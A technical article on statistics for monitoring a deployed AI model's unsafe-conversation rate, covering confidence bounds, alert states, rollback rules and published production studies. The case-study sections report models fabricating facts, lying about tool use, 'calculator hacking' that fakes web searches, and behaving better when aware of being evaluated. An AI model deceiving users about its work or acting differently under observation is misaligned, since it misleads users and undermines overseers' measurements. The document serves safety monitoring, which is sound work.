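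The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that the share of cases wrongly flagged never rises above its level in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption, but in a safety log a small violation can be as large as the limit. If an update raises false positives from 1% to 2% of conversations, the monitor will show a rise of one percentage point with no change in safety. The monitor could also miss a new kind of failure that the second model doesn't recognise. An operator can use the monitor's signal to decide when to send more conversations to human graders, but not as evidence that the limit has been crossed.

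### A declaration, a display and an alarm

For a one-time declaration, the operator should fix the sample size in advance and check the Clopper–Pearson bound once, because this method needs the fewest conversations for a given chance of passing. An operator who will check the results along the way, or who wants to declare as soon as the evidence allows, should use the betting rule, and must choose it before the log begins.

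The mixture sequence since the last update is the safest interval to put beside the rolling reading on a standing display, because a colleague can look at any moment and quote it. The ordinary Wilson interval around the rolling average is still useful for judging how noisy the current reading is, but it shouldn't trigger any action.

A CUSUM or weighted chart gives the fastest alarm. The operator should set the chart's average run length from the number of false alarms that staff can investigate, then check it by simulation with clusters like those in the real log. Bets restarted each day are a good alternative when the operator needs a guarantee against a fixed limit and can accept a delay of up to about a day. Whether an alarm should lead to a review or directly to a rollback depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

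## What do OpenAI's published production rates show about these errors?

Sampling error is often the smallest problem in samples as large as OpenAI's. The company based its published misbehaviour rates on hundreds of thousands of conversations, enough to estimate the rate of a common failure to within a few percent of its true value. But the rates changed from week to week, and one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21 for reasons that confidence intervals don't account for.

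### Forecasts checked against live traffic

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They wanted to predict, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave. They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checked replies from live traffic, and the researchers compared the two misbehaviour rates.

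For GPT-5.4, the live sample was about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The researchers registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the live results.

The table lists some of the GPT-5.4 rates per 100,000 assistant turns, from most to least common. The last column gives the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for each live rate, assuming it came from 700,000 independent turns.

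| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Live rate | Illustrative interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 309 to 336 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 196 to 218 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 103 to 118 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 58 to 70 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 31 to 40 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 13 to 19 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 to 5.4 |
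| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being evaluated | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |

The rarest behaviour occurred only about 15 times in 700,000 turns, so the upper end of the confidence interval for its rate is almost three times the lower end.

All these rates are far below 1%, but whether GPT-5.4 would meet a 1% limit depends on which categories count as unsafe. The 11 categories of disallowed content make up at most 0.31% of turns. Adding the other nine, which include fabricated facts and false claims of finished work, raises the maximum to 1.44%. The true total is lower if some turns fall into several categories. The choice of categories matters much more than the width of any interval in the table.

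Williams and colleagues report the grader's output without correcting for its errors. The grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 turns for self-harm, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.004% of safe turns in that category. Even that maximum would be excellent by the standards of the earlier examples, but most of the self-harm flags could still be false.

### Missing counts

These intervals are only illustrative because the paper gives rates but not the counts used to calculate them. The GPT-5.4 rates come from a "validation split" of unstated size. If that split held half the conversations, the intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide.

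The stated sample sizes don't always fit the rates either. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5 and gives the model's live rate of extremist content as 0.1 per 100,000. But a single occurrence in 200,000 is a rate of 0.5 per 100,000. A nonzero rate that rounds to 0.1 would require a sample of at least 667,000 turns.

The GPT-5.2 rates have a similar problem, which shows up in how the paper handles zero counts. Williams and colleagues measure most forecast errors as ratios, and a ratio to zero is infinite. To avoid this, they add half an occurrence to each count and one turn to each sample, which gives the mean of the Jeffreys posterior. In a sample of 200,000, this adds about 0.25 per 100,000 to a rare rate. Yet the smoothed and unsmoothed GPT-5.2 rates differ by at most 0.1 per 100,000, and several are identical to one decimal place, which suggests a sample of more than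 500,000. The live rates may come from more data than the paper lists, but a reader can't compute a reliable interval without knowing the sample size.

Smoothing also affects how large an error looks. If a simulation of 200,000 turns contains no extremist content, the smoothed forecast is 0.25 per 100,000, and a live rate of 2 per 100,000 would count as an eightfold error. If the simulation contained one instance, the forecast would be 0.75 and the error less than threefold. For the rarest categories, a large ratio may therefore depend on one or two simulated replies.

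### Noticing a new kind of failure

Researchers can only measure the rate of a failure they have thought to look for. Williams and colleagues therefore also ran an automated audit for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, and calculated how common such a behaviour would have to be for the audit to find it.

They assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that were common enough to matter. Dividing the 5% equally gives each behaviour a 0.5% allowance. The threshold is the smallest rate θ that satisfies:

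P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 turns) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, 700,000 × θ. It falls to 0.5% when the expected number is about 20. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or one turn in 35,000 (0.00286%).

With only one possible new behaviour, the expected number of occurrences would need to be 15.7 and the threshold would be 0.0022%. If a single occurrence were also enough for the audit to find it, the rule of three would apply and the threshold would be 0.0004%. Most of the difference comes from requiring 10 occurrences.

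The audit found no new behaviour in GPT-5.4's live traffic. This supports the claim that no new behaviour had a rate above the threshold only if the audit finds every behaviour that occurs 10 times. If it recognised half of all occurrences and needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to 0.0057%. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is one retrospective success, which showed that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common.

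Measuring a known behaviour takes fewer occurrences. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lower limit for the method at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no occurrences.

The support assistant has much less traffic. Under the same assumptions, its operator would need about 20,000 conversations, or 20 days of logs, to notice a new failure that affects 0.1% of conversations. Noticing one that affects one conversation in 35,000 would take almost two years.

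### Rates that change from week to week

Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment, leaving out weeks with less than half the median weekly sample. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, but the opposite was true for the categories with the largest variation. They excluded GPT-5.4 from the weekly comparison because its data covered too little of its deployment.

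They caution that OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments. Some of the variation may come from these product changes rather than from different requests. The cause matters for explaining why a rate changed, but an interval that assumes a constant rate is wrong either way.

Some of the variation must also be sampling noise. Suppose the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over 14 weeks, and a behaviour had a constant rate of 35 per 100,000. An average week would contain five occurrences, but the worst week would typically contain about nine and the best about two. The weekly rate would appear to vary more than fourfold even though the true rate was constant. Leaving out the weeks with the fewest conversations removes the noisiest rates, but sampling noise still affects the remaining weeks.

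An operator can check whether weekly counts vary more than a constant rate would allow. Suppose the support assistant has 7,000 conversations in each of four weeks, of which 22, 35, 51 and 32 are unsafe. The average count is 35. For k weeks of equal size with counts x and average x̄, the dispersion is:

Σ(x − x̄)²/[(k − 1)x̄]

If the rate is constant and conversations are independent, this ratio averages about 1. Here it is 434/105, or 4.1. A constant rate would produce a ratio at least that high only about 0.6% of the time, so the rate probably changed.

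The overall rate is 140 in 28,000, or 0.5%, with an ordinary Wilson interval of 0.42% to 0.59%. To allow for the extra variation, the operator can multiply the standard error by √4.1 and use a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, because there are only four weeks of data. This widens the interval to 0.23% to 0.77%. The one-sided upper bound is 0.70%, so the operator could still say that the average rate is below 1%, but could not claim to know it to within a tenth of a percentage point.

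This correction needs several weeks of data. With two weeks, as in the GPT-5.4 sample, the t-distribution has one degree of freedom and the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, which makes the interval so wide that it is nearly useless. The corrected interval covers only the average rate over the period. In the example, the true weekly rate appears to vary by about 0.15 percentage points around its average, so next week's rate could easily be 0.3% or 0.7%.

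Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period for their forecasts, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. An operator choosing a smoothing weight faces the same tradeoff between precision and lag.

### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the difference. If the forecast came from 200,000 simulated replies, it was based on about three occurrences, and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval would extend only to 4.4 per 100,000. At the live rate, those replies would have contained about 70 occurrences.

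To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. The model and conversations matched live traffic, so apart from sampling noise, any remaining difference came from the simulated environment. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search or a file may return something different when the request is repeated.

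More simulated conversations would not have corrected this bias. An operator can use such a forecast to choose a plausible true rate when planning a sample size, but shouldn't count simulated conversations as live ones to reach a declaration sooner.

Most forecasts were much better than this one. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For lying about tools, the simulation predicted 198.2 per 100,000 and the live rate was 206.8, while GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65.0. But assuming that each GPT-5.2 rate would stay the same worked about as well. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates changed substantially, and did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the change was at least a factor of 1.5.

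Clerical errors can also be larger than sampling errors. The registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, but the correct figure was 267.7. The mistake made the simulation look better by comparison, and Williams and colleagues corrected it after seeing the results.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by roughly a factor of three on average, and were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

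### Published counts and intervals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts for one simulation, so readers can compute intervals. OpenAI had two models continue the same 54,218 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. A monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

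The simulation could still have affected the comparison, because a model may behave better than usual when it is aware of being evaluated. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This makes evaluation awareness a less likely explanation for the difference but doesn't rule it out, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

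Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million live conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%.

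That interval covers only sampling error. A cheaper model first filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and in a validation test it kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of a problem. If it also discarded a tenth of the conversations in which users adopted distorted beliefs, the corrected rate would be 0.053%, which is above the top of the interval. Some distortion may also leave no sign in the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues describe their estimates as a likely lower bound. One week of data also can't show how much the rate changes over time. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers are unsure why.

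The two companies' rates can't be used to rank their models because they use different units and categories. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns. Anthropic's 0.076% is 76 of every 100,000 conversations, and a conversation contains many turns. Anthropic's category also includes fabricated information, which OpenAI counts separately.

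## How should a low-confidence reading be flagged, and what may it trigger?

A monitor should flag a reading as low-confidence whenever its confidence interval contains the limit, and the dashboard should show this as a separate result, neither a pass nor a breach. A low-confidence reading shouldn't trigger a disruptive automatic action by itself. It can justify a small step that the operator can quickly undo, such as sending one topic to human staff, if missing a real problem would do much more harm than a needless interruption.

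### Four states

Every reading falls into one of four states, depending on how its interval compares with the limit. The table uses the support assistant's 1% limit and one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds.

| State | Condition | Example | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Lower bound over 1% | 15 in 30 | The estimate, the interval and the time of the breach |
| Too little data | Lower bound not over 1%, fewer than 299 effective conversations | 0 in 50, 2 in 200 | The count and the upper bound, but no headline percentage |
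| Below the limit | Upper bound under 1% | 0 in 350 | The upper bound and the date of the check |
| Undetermined | At least 299 effective conversations, interval contains 1% | 2 in 299 | The estimate and the interval, in a neutral colour |

The software should test for "above the limit" first, because even a small log can be enough to show a very high rate. A clean log of 299 conversations is the smallest log that can show the assistant is below this limit.

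"Too little data" and "undetermined" are both low-confidence readings, but they need different responses. With too little data, waiting a few hours may be enough. If a reading is still undetermined after thousands of conversations, the true rate is probably close to the limit, and fixing the most common failure may be quicker than waiting.

These states should come from a plain count since the last update, not from the rolling average. At λ = 0.01, the rolling average's effective sample size never exceeds 199, so it could only show "too little data" or "above the limit".

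hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) suggests a shorter rule for language-model products, which is to track confidence intervals and investigate if the lower bound crosses the threshold. The effect depends on which rate the operator tracks. The lower bound on an unsafe rate rises above 1% only when the evidence points to a breach, but the lower bound on a safety rate is also below 99% in every low-confidence reading. After 50 clean conversations the safety rate's lower bound is 94.2%, so an operator who tracked that rate would investigate every new deployment.

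### The procedure

1. Compute the effective sample size, allowing for unequal weights and related conversations.
2. Correct for the grader's errors, or use human labels from a random sample.
3. Compute the lower and upper bounds, including any uncertainty in the grader correction.
4. Compare the bounds with the limit and assign the state.
5. Choose the response from the state and the severity of the possible harm.

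For example, people read a random 1,000 of a week's 7,000 conversations and find 4 unsafe. If the readers are accurate, the labels need no correction. Before any adjustment for differences between days, the upper bound on the unsafe rate is 0.9%, which would put the assistant below the limit. But if those differences give the sample a design effect of 1.5, it is equivalent to about 667 conversations with 2.7 unsafe. The bounds are then 0.1% and 1.1%, and the state is undetermined.

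These bounds suit a scheduled check. If the display updates after every conversation, the states should come from a confidence sequence instead. With the mixture of bets described earlier, the smallest clean log that supports a declaration then rises from 299 to 409 conversations, and 409 should replace 299 in the table.

### Fixed minimum counts

Many monitoring tools use a simpler rule and ignore the rate until they have a set number of observations. This can hide a clear failure or show a misleading pass. With a minimum of 299 conversations, the operator would ignore 15 unsafe ones in the first 30, although an assistant exactly at the limit would produce such a sample less than once in a billion trillion tries. If 2 of the first 299 are unsafe, the display shows 0.67%, which looks like a pass although the upper bound is 2.1%.

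Circuit breakers, which stop calls to a failing service, often have a minimum sample size of this kind. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the manual for a Java library, gives a default minimum of 100 calls and a default failure threshold of 50%. With a minimum of 10, the breaker won't trip even if the first nine calls all fail. A sample of 100 calls is large enough for a 50% threshold, since 50 failures in 100 calls give a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. It is too small for a 1% limit, because a single unsafe conversation in 100 would reach the threshold, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would have at least one in 39% of samples.

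A minimum sample size that rises as the event gets rarer is more sensible than a fixed 100. AWS's *Percentile-based alarms and low data samples* describes an option to ignore a percentile until there are enough observations, with more required for more extreme percentiles. An alarm on the slowest 1% of requests needs 1,000, and one on the slowest 0.1% needs 10,000. Such a minimum still takes no account of what the observations show.

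A minimum count is probably worth keeping alongside the interval rule. If one of the first five conversations is unsafe, the lower bound is 1.02%, which is over 1% and would count as a breach under the rule alone. That one label may also be wrong, since a grader with 99% specificity has a 4.9% chance of flagging at least one of five safe conversations. Two unsafe conversations in 30 also put the lower bound over 1%, and both could come from the same copied prompt.

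A reasonable safeguard is to require at least three unsafe conversations, from different customers and each confirmed by a person, before the state changes to "above the limit". The operator would still recognise immediately that 15 unsafe conversations in 30 is above the limit. The mixture sequence is already stricter, because its lower bound exceeds 1% only when at least eight conversations in 30 are unsafe.

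### Suppressing a figure or publishing a bound

*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out when the US agency considers a percentage too unreliable to print. It suppresses a percentage if the sample or the effective sample is smaller than 30, or if the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. It normally prints the percentage if the interval is no wider than 5 points. For widths in between, it suppresses the percentage if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate. An official reviews estimates based on zero events that pass the other tests, because a zero can be important information about a rare condition. In its annual report on the nation's health, the agency prints an asterisk in place of a suppressed figure.

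These rules would suppress a rate of 15 in 30, where the interval is 37 percentage points wide, and print a rate of 2 in 299, where it is 2.3 points wide. A safety monitor needs to do the opposite, because its operator wants to know whether the rate is above or below a limit, and even a very imprecise estimate can show that.

The outcome can also depend on whether the publisher reports the unsafe rate or the safety rate. For 2 unsafe conversations in 100, the interval is 6.8 points wide, which is 340% of the 2% unsafe rate but 7% of the 98% safety rate. Under the standards of Parker and colleagues, the agency would suppress the unsafe rate but could print the safety rate with a footnote about its complement. Comparing the interval with a limit gives the same state for both rates.

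*Why are death (mortality) rates for hospitals not shown in Hospital Compare?*, a 2008 answer from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explained that a US hospital was rated better or worse than the national death rate only if its whole 95% interval was above or below that rate. The site described the vast majority of hospitals as "No Different than the U.S. National Rate". For a small hospital, that label could mislead readers, because the interval might also contain a much higher death rate. On a dashboard, "Undetermined" is a more accurate label for readings whose interval includes the comparison rate.

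Meta's *Prevalence* explains that for rare violations, reviewers often find too few violating views to estimate a rate precisely, so the company reports only a 95% upper limit. In an early example, Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) put views of terrorist content at fewer than 3 in 10,000, and gave the same limit for child nudity and sexual exploitation. After 400 clean conversations, the support assistant's dashboard could similarly show "0 unsafe in 400, rate below 0.75%".

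Meta warns that a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in such a limit may not reflect a real change. In a log with no recorded violations, the limit depends only on the number of conversations, so it falls as the log grows even if the assistant stays the same. A new grader can also change a published figure. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. An operator who makes a similar switch should mark the date on the chart and measure the new grader's errors.

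### Alerts when traffic is low

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, explains why low traffic causes false alarms. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. A service with 10 requests an hour receives 7,200 in 30 days, so at that target its budget is about seven failures. One failure makes the hourly error rate 10%, uses 13.9% of the budget and triggers an immediate alert to an engineer. That error rate is 100 times the allowed 0.1%, although Google gives the figure as 1,000 times.

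Google recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. At a 1% limit, the support assistant's 30-day budget is 300 unsafe conversations, so these thresholds are 6 in an hour, 15 in six hours and 30 in three days. For the service with 10 requests an hour, 2% of the budget is 0.14 of a failure, so a single failure triggers the one-hour alert. Converting a threshold into a count is a quick way to check whether there is enough traffic to use it.

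These alerts compare an observed rate with a threshold without using a confidence interval. An assistant with a true rate of 0.8%, which meets the limit, would have more than 30 unsafe conversations in about 10% of three-day windows. That false-alarm rate is acceptable for a ticket but not for a rollback.

Google measures the error rate over a long window and a short one, a twelfth as long, and alerts only when both rates exceed the threshold. The long window is used to check that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short one to check that it is still happening. With a one-hour window alone, an alert can continue for an hour after the errors stop, but adding a five-minute window cuts this to about five minutes.

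The pairing works less well for the support assistant, which has only three or four conversations in five minutes. Google's one-hour threshold corresponds to an unsafe rate of 14.4%. Even at that rate, about 58% of five-minute windows would contain no unsafe conversations, so the alert would often fail to fire or keep switching off. The operator needs a short window longer than five minutes. Google Cloud also recommends pairing an alert for sudden problems with one for slow ones, and suggests setting a much higher threshold when traffic is low to make alerts less sensitive.

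Google's other remedies also have drawbacks:

- **Artificial requests** provide more data, but engineers can imitate only some of what users do. Successful artificial requests can also hide failures that affect real users.
- **Combining related services** gives a larger sample, but a small service could then fail completely without triggering an alert.
- **Changing the product** can make each failure less harmful. The operator could have staff approve any reply about disabling a safety device.
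- **A looser target or a longer window** reduces false alarms. But a looser target is a decision about how much harm to accept, and the operator shouldn't make it just to quiet an alert.

### When the data stop

A reading can look current long after the data have stopped. If the rolling average changes only when a conversation arrives, it stays at its last value through a night with no conversations, or for a week if the logging software is down that long.

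Some monitoring tools resolve an alert when its data goes missing. Grafana Labs' dashboard software does this when a data series has been missing for two evaluation intervals and other series still report. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes similar behaviour for alarms that follow several series at once. If the grader for Spanish conversations breaks, an active alert about them could therefore clear. Elastic's *Kibana alerting v2 no-data handling* calls this a "false recovery" and describes a separate no-data event to prevent it.

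Operators can set an ordinary CloudWatch alarm to count missing data as acceptable, count it as a breach, keep its current state, or move to a state called INSUFFICIENT_DATA once all the data are missing. For a rollback alarm on a metric that normally reports continuously, AWS suggests counting gaps as breaches, because a gap may mean that something is wrong. For a safety monitor, it is usually better to show "too little data" and urgently notify staff, since rolling back the assistant won't repair a broken grader.

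The support assistant's readings need two expiry rules. First, two hours without a graded conversation should remove the current state and alert staff. The assistant handles about eight conversations an hour even at night, so if customers arrive independently, the chance of a two-hour gap is less than one in a million. Second, the operator could count only the last 30 days and return to "too little data" if fewer than 299 effective conversations remain. A busy product will rarely fall below that number, but a version for a language with few speakers might do so every month.

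### Entry and exit limits

An alert near its threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. Grafana Labs' *Recovery thresholds for alerts* (2024) introduced a separate threshold for clearing the alert, to reduce this switching. Grafana Labs' *Grafana-managed alert rule "Recovering" state* (2025) added a minimum time that an alert stays active after the reading recovers.

Suppose the control chart starts an alert when the rolling average reaches 3.1%, and an unsafe conversation pushes the average to 3.5%. With a single threshold, the alert ends after 13 safe conversations, or about 19 minutes, and the next unsafe one may start it again. With a separate exit threshold of 1.5%, the alert lasts for 85 safe conversations, or about two hours. The lower exit threshold also means the alert takes longer to end after a real fix.

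The four states also need a rule for when each one ends. Once the evidence has shown that the assistant is above the limit, a later interval that merely contains the limit shouldn't clear it. That state should end only when the upper bound falls below 1% or when a corrected version starts a new log. A single unsafe conversation can end the "below the limit" state. If it follows 299 clean ones, the upper bound jumps from just under 1% to 1.6%. A slightly different exit limit won't prevent this, so it is simpler to update that state only at scheduled checks.

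### Inconclusive rollouts

Some release software already treats inconclusive evidence as a separate result. Argo Rollouts releases a new version gradually and checks its measurements along the way. According to Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, a successful check lets the rollout continue, a failed one aborts it, and an inconclusive one pauses it until a person decides. In one example, the check succeeds if at least 90% of requests succeed, fails if fewer than 50% do, and is inconclusive in between.

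An operator can apply Argo Rollouts' success and failure conditions directly to a safety limit, with success defined as an upper bound under 1% and failure as a lower bound over 1%. The operator needs to define both explicitly because, in the manual's examples, a missing value counts as a failure if only a success condition is defined, but as inconclusive if both conditions are simple comparisons. Version 1.8.2 also fixed a fault that allowed promotion after an inconclusive background check.

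Teams can forget a paused rollout. CircleCI's *Inconclusive Deployments* describes a dedicated badge, a message giving the reason to whoever started the release, and automatic cancellation after a set time. A safety monitor should have a similar deadline. For example, if the support assistant is still undetermined after two weeks, its owner should have to fix it, restrict it or accept the risk in writing.

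### When waiting does harm

The main objection to withholding action is that a harmful system keeps running while evidence accumulates. If an assistant's true rate of unsafe conversations is 2%, twice the limit, a single check needs about 900 conversations to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above the limit. On average, 18 of those conversations will be unsafe, nine more than the limit allows. Some actions should therefore be allowed before there is proof that the rate exceeds the limit.

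Expected costs give a better standard. Let P be the probability that the true rate is above the limit, C_false the cost of acting needlessly, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when the rate is too high. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

P > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

A confidence interval doesn't give the probability that the true unsafe rate is above a limit, so the operator needs a prior to calculate it. With the Jeffreys prior, 2 unsafe conversations in 200 give a probability of about 55% that the true rate is above 1%. If missing a rate above the limit is four times as harmful as a false stop, the operator should act when the probability is above 20%, so this reading is enough. If a false stop is four times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 80% and the operator should wait.

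Each possible step has its own threshold for evidence. Sending heater questions to staff for an afternoon causes little disruption, so weak evidence can justify it. Shutting down an assistant that customers rely on for urgent help needs much stronger evidence. Some automatic tools can reasonably act after only a few failures because their actions are limited and temporary. Envoy's *Outlier detection* describes a program that distributes requests among servers. By default, Envoy uses a server's success rate only after 100 requests in ten seconds, but it removes a server from use after five consecutive errors. The removal lasts 30 seconds at first, and Envoy then returns the server to service automatically. By default, Envoy removes no more than 10% of the servers, though it can always remove at least one.

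The weakest part of this calculation is the prior. Before any conversations, the Jeffreys prior gives a 94% probability that the rate is above 1%. After 50 clean conversations, the probability is still 31%. With a threshold of 20%, the operator would restrict even a perfect assistant until it had 82 clean conversations. With the earlier Beta(1, 299) prior from pre-release tests, the probability for a reading of 2 in 200 falls from 55% to 12%, so the operator would no longer restrict the assistant. The operator should therefore choose the prior before launch and check whether another reasonable prior would change the decision.

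The rule also shouldn't use the rolling average. At λ = 0.01, one new unsafe conversation after a long clean record counts as about 2 unsafe conversations in 199, so with the Jeffreys prior and a 20% threshold, every unsafe conversation would trigger the step.

With a single C_miss, a rate of 1.1% also counts as just as harmful as a rate of 10%. Assigning a cost to each unsafe conversation avoids this and doesn't require the limit. After 2 unsafe conversations in a sample of 200, the average rate under the Jeffreys prior is 1.24%, so a day's traffic of 1,000 conversations would contain about 12 unsafe ones. Having staff handle all 1,000 is worthwhile if preventing one unsafe conversation is worth more than the extra cost of having staff handle about 80 conversations.

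### One severe event

Some events justify action whatever the rate, because the rate gives a rude reply the same weight as a dangerous one. An assistant with 20 unsafe conversations in 10,000 is clearly below the 1% limit. But if it told a customer in one of those 20 how to bypass a thermal fuse, the operator should stop that advice immediately, because the next customer who asks could be hurt.

Google makes a similar exception for valuable requests that users can't retry. It says that investigating every such failure may make business sense, but that the alert comes too late to prevent the harm. For the most serious failures, the operator needs a check that runs before the customer sees the reply.

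Staff should confirm a severe flag quickly, but they may need to act first. In the earlier grading example, only 8% of flags were correct. Under the rule that weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false pause, an unconfirmed flag from that grader still justifies a temporary pause if a miss is more than about 11 times as harmful.

### New versions

Every new version of the assistant should start with the label "insufficient data", however good the old version's record was, because a green label carried over from the old version would describe a different assistant. New CloudWatch alarms also start in an insufficient-data state, according to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot my CloudWatch alarm in the INSUFFICIENT_DATA state?*

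A gradual rollout limits the harm in the meantime, but only the harm done during delays of a fixed length, such as the time staff take to respond. If the new version has a true rate of 3%, the control charts described earlier need about 185 conversations to signal. Five or six of those will be unsafe, whether they take four and a half hours at full traffic or almost two days at a tenth of it. If staff then take a day to respond, the assistant produces about 30 more unsafe conversations at full traffic and three at a tenth.

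Restoring a version after a stop also requires a large enough test. By default, Resilience4j waits one minute, allows 10 trial calls, and resumes service if the failure rate is below the threshold. That can work for a service that is either up or down, but an assistant with a true unsafe rate of 5% would complete 10 conversations with none unsafe about 60% of the time. At a 1% limit, the trial should be as large as the original declaration test.

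Frequent updates can keep an assistant in the first state forever. If the operator updates it every six hours, each version handles only about 250 conversations. A second count that runs across updates would show whether the product as a whole is above the limit, but it can't clear any one version.

### Small groups

Splitting the traffic can also hide a bad rate. Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 conversations are unsafe. The lower bound on the unsafe rate is 1.3%, so the assistant is above the limit. If the operator splits the traffic into 20 groups of 50 and each has one unsafe conversation, every group shows "too little data" and nobody sees a breach.

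KFF Health News reported that Medicare didn't try to classify 1,896 US hospitals on heart attack readmissions because they had too few cases. Medicare and Yale researchers had developed a measure covering patients with all conditions, which could make the classifications more accurate.

Pooling can hide a breach in one group. Suppose a day's logs contain five unsafe conversations, all among the 50 in one language. The overall rate is 0.5% and its state is undetermined, but the lower bound for that language is 4%, far above the limit. The operator should therefore check the total first and then a list of groups fixed in advance, with the error allowance divided among them. With 20 groups, five unsafe conversations in 50 would still count as a breach.

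### Matching the response to the state

The table gives suggested responses for the support assistant. "Serious harm" means a realistic chance of injury or a large financial loss.

| State or event | Minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Keep running and grade more conversations | Limit the rollout and send risky topics to staff |
| Undetermined | Have people review the flagged conversations and set a deadline | Take any reversible step that passes the cost test, automatically if it is cheap |
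| Below the limit | Continue routine sampling | Continue routine sampling and review every severe flag |
| Above the limit | Have staff choose a fix or a rollback the same day | Roll back automatically to a version with a better record |
| One confirmed severe event, in any state | Not applicable | Disable the feature involved and investigate immediately |
| No graded conversations for two hours | Repair the logging or the grader | Also limit risky features until grading resumes |

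An alarm from a control chart should trigger a review in every state, including "below the limit", because a plain count with a long good record responds slowly to new failures. If the review finds several genuine failures with a common cause, staff can act on that cause without waiting for the state to change.
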